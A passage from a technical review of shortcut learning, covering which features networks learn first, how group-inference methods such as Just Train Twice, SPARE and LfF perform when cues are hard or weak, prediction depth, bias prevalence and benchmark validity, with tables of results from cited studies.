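### Which features networks prefer

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures. They first tested which features untrained networks already represented by fitting a linear classifier to the activations in the upper layers. Colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture, in both AlexNet and ResNet-50.

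Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on data in which two features always matched the label, so either was enough to predict it. The trained networks represented colour better than shape, and shape better than texture, the same order as before training. This suggests that we could guess which of two features a network will favour by checking, before training, which is easier to read from the network. The less well represented feature was sometimes harder to read from the trained network than from the untrained one. But they measured what the trained networks represented, not which feature the networks learned first.

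In a second experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 bits. One half of each string held a feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half held one that requires an exclusive-or computation. The harder feature matched the label 90 percent of the time, and the easier one matched it between 50 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the setting. In some cases, the easier feature suppressed the harder one despite predicting the label less well.

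Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, likewise trained networks on data with several equally useful cues. The networks tended to rely on simple cues, such as colour and, in images of people, ethnicity. Scimeca and colleagues explain this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a rule. Far more settings of a network's weights implement a rule with a short description than one with a long description, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

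One can build a core-first dataset from such a ranking by taking the label from a preferred feature and the cue from a less preferred one. The rankings do not show how large the gap between the two features must be before early errors reveal the minority examples.

### Parities and staircases

Qiu and colleagues can adjust that gap in their Boolean datasets, which consist of the strings of $+1$ and $-1$ entries described in the theory above. The label always equals the core feature, so no labels are wrong. For a correlation strength of 90 percent, they draw 90 percent of the strings from those where the core and spurious features agree and the rest from those where the features disagree.

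Both features are parities (products of entries) in some of the datasets and staircases in others. The staircases used here keep only the sign of the sum:

$$\mathrm{sc}_d(x)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } x_1+x_1x_2+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_d\ge 0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A higher degree $d$ makes either kind of feature harder to learn. In the main experiments, a network with 100 hidden units trains on a stream of fresh strings. The *core correlation* measures its progress as the share of uniformly random strings it classifies correctly minus the share it gets wrong. A core correlation of $r$ means an accuracy of $(1+r)/2$, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect network scores 1.

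With parities of degree 4 for the cue and 10 for the core feature, the network first follows the cue completely and only later learns the core feature. With staircases of degree 7 and 14, it learns both features at the same time, starting with the shortest products.

The reason is that every product in a staircase, including the first few, is correlated with the label by itself. No single entry of a parity is, so learning part of a parity doesn't help the network predict the label. By the paper's lemmas, the correlation between $x_1$ and the label is 0.21 for a core staircase of degree 14. The corresponding correlation for a cue of degree 7 is 0.31 multiplied by $2\times0.9-1$, or 0.25, and for a cue of degree 10 it is about 0.20. (These figures are calculated from the lemmas, which are only approximate when both degrees are even.) The two staircases therefore look about equally easy to learn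 at the start of training, and the cue gets ahead mainly because it has fewer steps.

### Scoring a guessed minority

Qiu and colleagues use two scores to judge whether a method has found the minority. If $A$ is the set of examples that the method picks and $B$ is the true minority, then

$$\text{Jaccard}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\qquad\qquad\text{containment}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}$$

Containment is the share of the picked examples that belong to the minority, so it can be high even if the method finds only a few minority examples. The Jaccard score also falls when the method misses minority examples, and it reaches 1 only if the picked set and the minority are identical. If a method picks the whole training set, both scores equal the minority's share of that set, which is 0.1 at a correlation strength of 90 percent.

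The Jaccard score is very sensitive to errors on the majority. Suppose the first model misclassifies a share $a$ of the minority and a share $b$ of the majority, and the correlation strength is $\lambda$. Then the error set scores

$$\text{Jaccard}=\frac{(1-\lambda)\,a}{(1-\lambda)+\lambda b}$$

Even if the model misclassifies every minority example, the score drops to 0.5 once it also misclassifies 11 percent of majority examples at $\lambda=0.9$, or 5 percent at $\lambda=0.95$. A modest number of difficult examples is enough to cause that many errors.

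A method can also work well despite a low score. Liu and colleagues reported an error set for Waterbirds with 257 images, roughly 117 of them minority images. That gives a containment of about 0.46 and a Jaccard score of only about 0.3, yet Just Train Twice worked well there. Many of the majority images in that set came from the rarer class, so repeating them helped to balance the classes. Repeating such images wouldn't have this benefit in a dataset with equally common classes. The scores therefore need to be read together with the final model's accuracy.

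### Just Train Twice and SPARE with easy and hard cues

Qiu and colleagues stopped the first model after every epoch, used each method to guess which examples were in the minority, and scored the guesses. Two of the methods were Just Train Twice, which picks the misclassified examples, and Yang and colleagues' SPARE, which clusters the network's outputs within each class. Both found the minority in the parity data, where the cue is much easier to learn than the core feature.

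One caption in the paper reverses the parity degrees for this comparison, giving 10 for the cue and 4 for the core feature. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the other parity experiments use 4 for the cue and 10 for the core feature, and the main text describes the cue in this case as much easier. If the caption were right, the dataset would be core-first, and the success of both methods would be very hard to explain.

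The difficult tests were two datasets with a closer match between cue and core feature:

- The *hard staircase* data have 60,000 strings, a cue of degree 10, a core feature of degree 14 and a correlation strength of 90 percent.
- The *hard domino* data join two photographs into one picture. The core feature is whether one photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the cue is whether the other shows a truck or a car. The correlation strength is 95 percent.

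On both the staircase and domino data, the best Jaccard score at any epoch stayed below 0.5. Qiu and colleagues then took the best guess of the minority group from any epoch and trained a second model with the guessed examples repeated. Worst-group accuracy was 0.42 on the staircase data and 0.53 on the domino data, and both tasks had two classes. This test was generous because picking the best epoch requires knowing the true groups.

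They also compared the final core correlation of several methods. Two of these rank examples instead of counting errors. One picks the examples with the highest loss, and the other picks those on which an early and a later model disagree most. Both pick as many examples as there are in the true minority. The accuracies in the table are converted from the core correlations.

| Training | Hard staircase | Accuracy | Hard domino | Accuracy |
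|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on data without the spurious correlation | 0.76 | 88% | 0.70 | 85% |
| ERM | 0.56 | 78% | 0.375 | 69% |
| Just Train Twice | 0.28 | 64% | 0.15 | 57.5% |
| SPARE | 0.15 | 57.5% | 0.02 | 51% |
| Highest loss | −0.31 | 34.5% | −0.22 | 39% |
| Highest disagreement | 0.28 | 64% | 0 | 50% |
| ERM, last layer retrained on balanced data | 0.62 | 81% | 0.55 | 77.5% |

Every method that guesses the minority did worse than plain ERM on both datasets. Even the 0.28 on the staircase data is not far above the 0.21 that a classifier would score by always answering $+1$. Ties in the sum count as $+1$, so a staircase of degree 14 equals $+1$ on about 60 percent of random strings.

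The last row shows that the networks had learned a good deal about the core feature. Qiu and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by retraining only the last layer on data without the spurious correlation, though this requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

In the coloured digits, the damage came from wrong labels. The staircase data have no wrong labels, but Just Train Twice still lowered accuracy by 14 points, so difficult examples with correct labels can also do serious harm.

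A likely reason, which the paper does not give, is that the early model has learned only the first few products of the core staircase. Its errors include many strings on which these products predict the wrong label, regardless of the cue. Repeating those strings weakens the correlation between the first products and the label, which the network needs in order to learn the longer products. The negative scores in the table fit this explanation, because a model that trains heavily on another model's mistakes can learn the reverse of a partly correct rule, much as LfF learned the reverse of colour on CMNIST.

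The core feature is not clearly easier to learn than the cue in either dataset. The cue still has the lower degree in the staircase data, and telling trucks from cars is probably easier than telling cats from dogs. The methods failed before the core feature became the one learned first.

### A hard cue still slows the core feature

Qiu and colleagues found that even spurious cues that are hard to detect interfere with learning. They counted the epochs until the core correlation reached 0.95, with cues of different degrees and with no spurious correlation. Simpler cues caused longer delays, but even a cue nearly as complex as the core feature delayed learning noticeably.

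With unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly despite the delay, even at a correlation strength of 99 percent. With a limited training set, the delay lowered final accuracy. When the network had only 20,000 strings to learn a parity from, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. Results for staircases varied much less from run to run.

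Correlation strength had a less gradual effect than the cue's difficulty. Learning time changed little up to a strength of about 80 percent, then rose steeply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because the cue's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only above a certain correlation strength, and because the cue is harder for the network to unlearn at high strengths.

They saw similar delays in domino images with trucks and cars as the core feature. The cues, from easiest to hardest, were the digits 0 and 1, the digits 7 and 9, and pictures of dresses and coats. Networks pretrained on a large image collection were more robust to all three cues because they could recognize the core feature well from the start. Such pretraining can therefore reduce a network's tendency to learn the shortcut before the core feature, without any change to the data.

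The hard domino data fall in the middle range of cue difficulty. The spurious correlation lowered the accuracy of ERM from 85 to 69 percent, so the cue was worth removing, but it was hard enough to learn that neither Just Train Twice nor SPARE could find the examples that contradicted it.

### Making the cue less reliable

Another way to weaken a cue is to leave it easy but have it match the label less often. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023) did this with CMNIST in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*. They built five training sets, each with 20 percent of the labels wrong, so shape matched the label 80 percent of the time. Colour disagreed with the label on 10 to 30 percent of the images, depending on the set. Creager and colleagues had done the opposite, fixing the colour noise and varying the share of wrong labels.

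As the colour noise rose, ERM did better on a test set where colour usually pointed to the wrong label, because colour was less useful for predicting the training labels. EIIL failed, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its reference model, an ERM network that no longer relied on colour alone.

We can calculate how the errors of such a model change by using a reference model that fits the training distribution as well as possible. When colour and shape point to different labels, the odds this model gives to colour's label are the odds that colour matches the true label divided by the 4-to-1 odds that shape does.

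| Colour noise | Probability given to colour's answer in a conflict | Minority share of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 100% |
| 15% | 59% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% | 60%, if ties are broken at random |
| 25% | 43% | 25% |
| 30% | 37% | 30% |

The model's confidence changes smoothly, but its errors change all at once. Below 20 percent noise they are exactly the minority examples. Above it they are exactly the mislabelled ones, and the minority is no more common among them than in the whole training set. (This describes a perfectly fitted model. A real network learns colour first and may go on using it beyond the crossing point, particularly if training stops early.)

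EDNIL, the method Huang and colleagues propose, did not collapse in this way. It trains a network with several output heads, assigns each example to the head that predicts it best, and treats each head's examples as one environment. A second network learns features that work in all the environments, and its progress feeds back into how the examples are divided. At 15 percent colour noise, with colour matching the label on only 10 percent of the test images, ERM reached 21.7 percent accuracy, EIIL 63.1 and EDNIL 75.2. EDNIL's accuracy stayed close to that of IRM with ideal environments as the noise changed. But EDNIL too receives only inputs and labels, so the theorem of Lin and colleagues applies. If colour were the core feature in data with the same distribution, EDNIL would still discard it.

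The experiments also show how ordinary validation can mislead a user of EIIL. On Waterbirds, Huang and colleagues tried EIIL with reference models trained for 100 and 500 steps. The 500-step model led to slightly higher validation accuracy, 95.8 against 94.7 percent, but the two performed very differently on the test groups, and a better-fitted reference model is riskier there. Huang and colleagues expect choosing a reference model to be even harder when the spurious correlation is weak.

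### Making the core feature harder

In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) kept the cue simple and varied the core feature. Each input is a point in a plane with two binary properties, $A$ and $B$. The network has to predict $A$, and $B$ is the potential shortcut. In most of the training data $B$ depends on $A$, but in a smaller part $B$ is independent of $A$, which supplies minority examples.

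In the WINDMILL dataset, the boundary between the two values of $A$ has an adjustable shape, and the boundary for $B$ is simpler. As the boundary for $A$ became more complicated, networks of a fixed size relied more on $B$, and their accuracy fell further when $B$ no longer depended on $A$. Larger networks could handle a more complicated boundary before they shifted to $B$, so the difficulty of a core feature depends on the network as well as the data.

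In the second dataset, CIRCLES, a straight line can separate the clusters by either property, and both features are about equally easy to learn. ERM hardly used the shortcut until about 99 percent of the data came from the part where $B$ depends on $A$. When training drew separate batches from the two parts, the model could learn the right boundary with 1 percent of the data coming from the independent part.

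In WINDMILL, smaller networks relied more on the shortcut. When Sreekumar and Boddeti made the clusters overlap, so that no boundary could predict $A$ perfectly, larger networks relied on it more, especially when independent data were scarce. A small identification model, chosen because it can learn only simple cues, may therefore use the cue less than a larger one would when the core feature is noisy. Sreekumar and Boddeti did not test any group inference method, so the consequences for Just Train Twice are a guess.

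### Differences between examples

In all these datasets, difficulty is treated as a property of a whole feature. In photographs it also varies between images, since one bird fills the frame and another is hidden in the reeds. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) built a method on such differences in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*.

Mulchandani and Kim point out that earlier work studied cues with a much stronger signal than the core feature, such as datasets in which 97 percent of a class has the spurious feature. That makes it easy to tell which examples contain the cue. They study settings with a weaker cue, where the network still learns the spurious correlation but existing techniques fail. In these settings, a few key examples are responsible for most of that learning, and removing a small part of the training data that contains them breaks the correlation. According to the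 university's announcement by Shipman (2025), the researchers remove the examples that are hardest for the network to learn "without causing significant adverse effects".

Just Train Twice repeats hard examples instead of removing them, and repeating a picture whose bird is barely visible can train the network to use the background. Such pictures are rarely repeated when the cue is strong, because the early model can use the background to classify them correctly, but they are more likely to end up in the error set when the cue is weak. Mulchandani and Kim's result suggests that a small number of them could have a large effect, although confirming this would require a direct comparison of repeating and removing the same examples.

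### Contests between features of a text

Some features are also easier than others for language models to learn. In 2026, researchers paired 37 features of short passages and tested which feature in each pair a classifier learned, using a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The features included language, the presence of code, emotional tone and lying. For each pair, the training data contained only two of the four combinations. One training set had Spanish passages with code in one class and English prose in the other. Testing the classifier on Spanish prose and English code showed that it had learned language rather than code.

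A single number for each feature, its *strength*, predicted most of the results, much as ratings predict the results of chess games. In pairs left out when calculating the strengths, the feature with the higher strength won 92.4 percent of the contests when the researchers trained the whole model, and 96.5 percent when they fitted only a linear classifier to its activations. Language was among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. A detector of lies is therefore likely to learn some other feature that correlates with lying in its training data. A detector of Spanish would be more likely to learn its core feature, since few other features are as strong as language.

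The ranking depended on the training method, as the strengths from training the whole model and from the linear classifier had a rank correlation of only 0.63. The ranking could also depend on how the researchers paired the values. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed.

Results were unstable when the two features were nearly equal in strength. In about 40 percent of the training runs for such pairs, the model gave the same answer for almost every passage and used neither feature. Training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used. An identification model trained on two equally easy features might be just as unpredictable.

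The contests do not test early errors directly, because training data with a perfect correlation contain no minority examples. In another experiment, the researchers added one of the missing combinations, with labels that followed the weaker feature. The model then classified the remaining combination correctly for 69 percent of the pairs, but failed systematically when one feature was much stronger than the other. AI systems carried out most of this project, with only a light review of the code, and the write-up gives a more than 50 percent chance that at least one conclusion is wrong. The broad ranking is more trustworthy than any single contest because it also held up well in other language models.

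### Gradual or abrupt failure

Nobody has yet raised the difficulty of a cue in small steps and measured at each step how well Just Train Twice finds the minority examples. Qiu and colleagues compared a few fixed settings. Most experiments with finer steps varied the cue's reliability, the share of wrong labels or the difficulty of the core feature. Whether the method fails gradually as the cue gets harder therefore has to be inferred from these experiments.

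Whether group inference gets worse suddenly or gradually as the cue gets harder probably depends on the kind of feature. With parities, the lower-degree feature is much easier to learn from the start, so there is almost no middle range. Early errors should therefore stop marking the minority quite suddenly as the cue's degree rises past that of the core feature. With staircases, the first products are about equally easy to learn even when the degrees differ greatly, so group inference should get worse gradually as more majority examples enter the error set.

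Photographs are probably more like staircases, because a network can learn part of what distinguishes a cat from a dog and get some images right. Photographs also vary in difficulty, so even a perfectly fitted model would change its answers on different images at quite different noise levels. On coloured digits, it would change them all at the same level, because all conflicts between colour and shape are much alike. Real networks change their answers more gradually, even on coloured digits. In the label-noise test of Creager and colleagues, EIIL passed through an intermediate range before it failed.

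The final model can get worse abruptly even when the error set gets worse gradually. In the earlier reweighting calculation, the final model switched to another feature as soon as the number of repeats passed a threshold. A number of repeats tuned on a dataset with an easy cue could pass that threshold on one with a slightly harder cue.

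## Measurements on real datasets: how common it is for the core feature to be learned first

Researchers chose the standard benchmarks because ordinary training fails on them, so counting these datasets cannot show how often real ones are core-first.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, explicitly require that ERM do clearly worse on some groups than on others for a benchmark to be valid. This requirement is sensible for comparing repair methods, but in nearly all datasets chosen this way, the model will learn the spurious cue first. Qiu and colleagues noticed the same bias in the benchmarks commonly used for group inference methods, where the cue is much simpler than the core feature.

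### Prediction depth

One way to compare the difficulty of two features is to look at how many layers a network needs for each. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, use a measure called *prediction depth*, which earlier researchers had introduced to rate the difficulty of single examples. They compute it as follows:

1. Pass a subset of the training images through the network and store the output of every layer.
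2. Pass the example through the network too. At each layer, find the 29 stored images whose outputs are closest to the example's, and predict its label from theirs.
3. Take the earliest layer after which this prediction no longer changes.

In symbols, if $f^k(x)$ is the prediction from the neighbours at layer $k$, then

$$\mathrm{PD}(x)=\min\{k : f^k(x)=f^i(x)\ \text{for all } i>k\}$$

A half-trained network may not yet give a clear prediction. With two classes, Murali and colleagues therefore leave the depth undefined if each class makes up 40 to 60 percent of the neighbours at any of the last three layers. Using anywhere from 5 to 30 neighbours makes little difference.

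The average depth over a dataset measures how hard the task is for that network. It was 2.2 for handwritten digits, 3.9 for clothing, 5.0 for Japanese characters and 6.8 for small photographs. The four datasets fall in the same order on a cruder measure, the uncertainty of a group of linear models.

Murali and colleagues then joined pairs of pictures, with the core feature in the bottom half and a perfectly correlated cue in the top half. They trained a ResNet-18 on each combination and tested it with the top half blanked out.

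| Core feature (depth) | Cue (depth) | Accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | photographs (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Clothing (3.9) | digits (2.2) | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | photographs (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | digits (2.2) | 50.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | photographs (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | characters marked with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8% |

When the cue was harder to learn than the core feature, the network did not use it, even though the cue predicted every training label. When the cue was clearly easier, the network's accuracy without it was only slightly above chance. This fits the theory, in which even a perfect correlation cannot make a network learn a weaker cue first. Accuracy on ordinary held-out images was at least 98.9 percent in all six cases, so it did not show which feature the network was using.

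The result in the last row is the least predictable. The two depths differ by only 1.1, and accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points across runs. Murali and colleagues explain that the network learned different features depending on its random starting weights. A user in this situation couldn't rely on an error set, even if they had checked the same dataset once before.

These tests measure what the trained network uses. They contain no minority examples, so there are no error sets to examine. They show that a hard cue can be harmless at any correlation strength. Murali and colleagues call a cue *harmful* if breaking its correlation with the label would make the training labels harder for the model to predict, and *benign* otherwise. Nam and colleagues had earlier defined a benign bias by test accuracy.

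Whether a spurious cue is benign depends on the model as well as the data. In one example, the task is to distinguish even digits from odd ones, and each image has a white patch in the left corner if the digit is even and in the right corner if it is odd. A simple fully connected network learns to use the patch. The same patch is benign for a Deep Sets model, which cuts the image into pieces and ignores their positions, so it cannot detect which corner the patch is in.

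### Depth on medical images and animal photographs

Benign cues appear only in the synthetic part of the study. The real images came from datasets in which Murali and colleagues already suspected a cue or had added one, and the networks used it.

Two of the datasets combine chest X-rays from different sources. In one, the COVID-19 X-rays come from online repositories and the healthy ones from a hospital collection. In the other, 90 percent of the pneumonia X-rays come from one collection and 90 percent of the healthy ones from another. On both datasets, the network reached most of its predictions within the first four of its 121 layers. Heat maps showed that the regions influencing those layers were outside the lungs. Since both diseases mainly affect the lungs, the network was probably recognizing where each X-ray came from.

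The third medical dataset comes from a single source, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors treat this condition with a chest drain, so a visible drain is a strong clue that a patient has already been diagnosed. The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.94 when the sick patients had drains and 0.74 when they didn't. Average prediction depth was 53 in a version of the data where every sick patient had a drain and 75 in one where none did.

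A ResNet-18 trained on photographs of cows and birds, with a correlation strength of 90 percent between animal and background, reached 97.2 percent accuracy in training but only 59.9 percent on test images with the backgrounds exchanged. After training on balanced data, the network reached 80.2 percent on those test images, and its predictions settled in later layers.

### What a shallow peak can and cannot show

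Prediction depth is worth computing before anyone trusts an error set. A peak in the first layers shows that the network has found a very easy feature, but it doesn't show whether that feature is the spurious cue. CMNIST and MCOLOR, for example, would produce the same distribution of depths.

Murali and colleagues use knowledge about the task to judge whether a low depth is suspicious. Radiologists find a collapsed lung hard to detect, so a network that detects one in four layers may be relying on a spurious cue. The heat maps then help a person judge which parts of the image the network is using. This reasoning doesn't apply to easy tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, where an average depth of 2.2 doesn't indicate a problem.

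The absence of a peak may be more useful. If no feature is much easier than the rest, there is little reason to think the early errors identify the minority, and a user would do better not to use the error set. The NIH network is an intermediate case. Its depths peaked at layers 4, 40 and 88, which suggests that it used easy features for some patients and more complicated ones for others, so its early errors would have mixed causes.

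The peaks at layers 4 and 40 were present after one epoch and hardly changed afterwards, so a user could inspect them before saving an identification model. But Murali and colleagues didn't compare depths with the contents of error sets, and they looked mainly at datasets where they expected a cue. We therefore don't know how often this check would raise a false alarm.

Class imbalance can also distort measurements of learning order. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a test on bird images with two shortcuts. The network learned one shortcut faster than the true label. It learned the other more slowly than the label at first, because it began by predicting the larger class, landbird, for every image. Its final predictions still matched both shortcuts better than the true label, so the second shortcut would have seemed harmless if measured only early in training.

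### How strong and how widespread real correlations are

A cue also has to be correlated with the label before a network will learn it, and the correlations in the benchmarks are unusually strong. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, compared them with correlations in data that nobody had rigged. They use two quantities. The *magnitude* of bias for a value $a$ of the cue, such as "water background", is how far knowing $a$ shifts the distribution of labels:

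$$\rho_a=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y)\,\Vert\,P(y\mid a)\big)$$

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions and is zero if they are equal. The *prevalence* of bias is the share of examples whose cue value has a magnitude above some threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{Prv}=\sum_{a:\ \rho_a>\theta}P(a)$$

For Waterbirds, the group shares give a magnitude of over 0.9 for water backgrounds and over 0.4 for land backgrounds. Both exceed a threshold of 0.1, so every image counts as biased and the prevalence is 1. This threshold is low, because with two equally common classes, a cue value passes it if the label can be predicted from it correctly about 71 percent of the time.

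Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of only 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of photographs from the internet, and 0.15 for race and risk level in COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants with risk scores from a commercial algorithm. All the existing benchmarks in the comparison had a prevalence of 1.

An invented example shows the reason. Suppose 1,000 photographs show 500 men and 500 women, and 40 of them include a skateboard, 36 with a man and 4 with a woman. A skateboard is good evidence that the person is a man, with a magnitude of 0.51. Its absence is almost no evidence either way, since 48 percent of the people without one are men, and the magnitude there is below 0.001. Prevalence is 0.04. Kuang and colleagues prove more generally that, for two-valued attributes, a high prevalence requires the cue and the label to be about equally common and close to an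 even split. Curated benchmarks are built that way, but many objects in ordinary photographs are rare.

This evidence covers only a few pairs of attributes, most of them known from fairness research, so it isn't a survey of real data. There are also exceptions, such as CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which heavy makeup and gender are related much as in the constructed benchmarks. The two quantities measure only correlation, and Kuang and colleagues assume that the cue is the easier feature to learn.

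### Learning from Failure when the bias is weak or rare

Kuang and colleagues rebuilt two of Nam and colleagues' ten-class datasets, the coloured digits and the damaged photographs, to test methods under these conditions. They did not run this comparison on COCO or COMPAS. A strongly biased colour appears with its digit 98 percent of the time, a weakly biased one 50 percent, and an unbiased one 10 percent. The table gives accuracy on balanced test images.

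| Training data | ERM, digits | LfF, digits | ERM, photographs | LfF, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten values strongly biased | 53.4% | 64.6% | 35.4% | 39.0% |
| One value strongly biased | 89.8% | 63.3% | 65.1% | 54.1% |
| All ten values weakly biased | 91.7% | 69.7% | 64.3% | 55.4% |
| No bias | 94.1% | 70.2% | 67.9% | 52.0% |

LfF helped only in the first row, the usual benchmark. In the others it lowered accuracy by 9 to 27 points. With one strongly biased colour, accuracy fell even on minority digits, from 85.2 to 58.0 percent. Three methods descended from LfF also did worse than ERM in the last three rows.

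The cause is the examples that carry no biased cue, which Kuang and colleagues call bias-neutral. When only one colour is biased, most images are bias-neutral. The biased network can learn them only from the digit's shape, so it learns the core feature. Its loss on these images becomes small, so LfF gives them small weights, and the debiased network barely trains on the most informative part of the data.

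The last row matters for anyone who uses such a method as a precaution, because LfF lost 24 points even on digits with no spurious cue and no added label noise. Digit shape is evidently not easy enough to learn for the method to be harmless, though colour might be.

Kuang and colleagues also propose a fix that destroys the core feature in the images given to the biased network. For digits and most photographs, they cut the image into patches and shuffle them, which destroys shapes but keeps colours. With this change, LfF rose from 63.3 to 89.1 percent on the digits with one biased colour and from 70.2 to 93.2 percent on the unbiased digits. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice rose from 65.3 to 82.7 percent, close to the 83.5 percent of group DRO in the same setup. So even on a dataset where the background is learned first, the identification model had partly learned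 to recognise the birds, which degraded the error set.

The repair works because the user specifies the core feature. For CelebA, where the label is hair colour, Kuang and colleagues removed the colour from the images instead of shuffling patches. Shuffling patches on MCOLOR would destroy the cue and leave the core feature intact.

### Weak correlation and hard cues

A network can learn the core feature first either because the cue is hard to learn or because the cue is easy to learn but only weakly correlated with the label. In the kernel model of *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, the network learns the cue faster only if $\beta^s(2\lambda-1)>\beta^c$. A hard cue has a small $\beta^s$, and a weak correlation makes $2\lambda-1$ small.

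Rare cues fit in with a small extension that the paper does not make. If only a share $r$ of the examples carries the cue and the others contribute nothing to learning it, the factor becomes $r(2\lambda-1)$. The cue then has to be stronger than the core feature by these amounts:

| Cue | Factor | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| On every example, matches 95% of the time | 0.90 | 1.1 times |
| On every example, matches 71% of the time | 0.42 | 2.4 times |
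| On 8% of examples, matches 98% of the time | 0.08 | 13 times |

Colour is so much easier to learn than shape that a network may still learn colour first when it agrees with the label only 71 percent of the time. For a background and a bird, a factor of 2.4 could determine which is learned first. If the COCO figure is at all typical, many real cues would have to be much easier to learn than the core feature to be learned first.

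The two reasons call for different checks. To measure the cue's correlation with the label, one can label the cue on a sample of the data and count. To find out whether the cue is hard to learn, one has to train a network to predict it on data where it is unrelated to the label. An easy but weakly correlated cue can become a shortcut if a new hospital or a new season strengthens the correlation. A cue that is harder than the core feature should stay harmless for the same network even then.

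Measurements that record only how a trained network behaves mix how easy a feature is to learn with how strongly it correlates with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* scores how available a feature is to a network, and the score for the same shortcut rises with its correlation with the label. Correlation strength also mattered in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), which added artificial correlations to hospital data and compared ERM with methods meant to work across hospitals. These methods were clearly better only when the correlation was extreme, in which case ERM did worse than chance once the correlation was reversed.

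### Which benchmarks measure spurious correlation

Bell and colleagues began with the problem that methods rank differently on different benchmarks. They used published results from *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of methods on datasets with underrepresented groups, to correlate the methods' worst-group accuracies between datasets. Accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of objects in varied contexts, were negatively correlated. The best method on Waterbirds, which retrains the last layer on balanced data, was the second worst on NICO++.

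They then set three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- ERM must fail, meaning that its accuracy differs between groups.
- The benchmark must discriminate, meaning that different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- Its results must agree with those of similar benchmarks more than with those of dissimilar ones.

The last requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one model by ERM and another with every example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. They compare how probable each model makes the correct labels of the worst test group:

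$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,\ M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y\mid X,\ M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

A high $K$ means that removing the correlation's influence helps the worst group a lot. In tests on altered versions of Waterbirds, $K$ rose with the correlation strength, fell when noise made the background harder to read and rose when noise made the bird harder to read. It therefore combines correlation strength, cue difficulty and core difficulty in one number, so a low $K$ can result from a weak correlation or a hard cue. Computing $K$ requires group labels.

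The two middle columns below are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column is higher when a benchmark agrees more closely with other benchmarks of similar $K$.

| Dataset | $K$ | Spread of ERM across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
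| Citybirds (urban and rural scenes) | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| CMNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | not given | not given |

ImageNetBG, which tests whether networks depend on image backgrounds, failed all three requirements. MultiNLI (a dataset of sentence pairs) and Animals vs. Plants failed the third.

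Two of the datasets rejected as benchmarks look like benign cases, where the core feature is learned first. Bell and colleagues made one of them, Animals vs. Plants, from photographs of species in Asia and Europe, with the continent as the cue. A linear classifier on a pretrained network's features separated animals from plants well but identified the continent no better than chance, so such a network is bound to learn the core feature first. On the other dataset, ImageNetBG, ERM was about equally accurate in every group, as one would expect if the network relied on the objects, but this doesn't prove that it learned them first.

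Five of the eleven datasets have a $K$ below 0.25, and Bell and colleagues also report a low value for Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from around the world on which networks do worse outside Western regions. $K$ measures the benefit of reweighting, which can be small for reasons other than what the network learns first, for instance because the worst group is hard. These values therefore don't establish that about half of datasets are not shortcut-first. The values for text and images also come from different networks and aren't comparable. The figures do show that a dataset can have a group on which networks do poorly without a spurious correlation being the main cause. On such a dataset, an error set would contain difficult examples, whatever the network learns first.

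Some benchmarks for related problems don't contain a misleading cue. *Spawrious* (2023) makes this point about WILDS-FMoW, a satellite image dataset in which the mix of labels differs between Africa and other regions. The test images were taken some years after the training images, but the correlation between region and label isn't reversed in them. A group inference method's poor results on this dataset are therefore weak evidence about the order in which features are learned.

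### Error sets on real text

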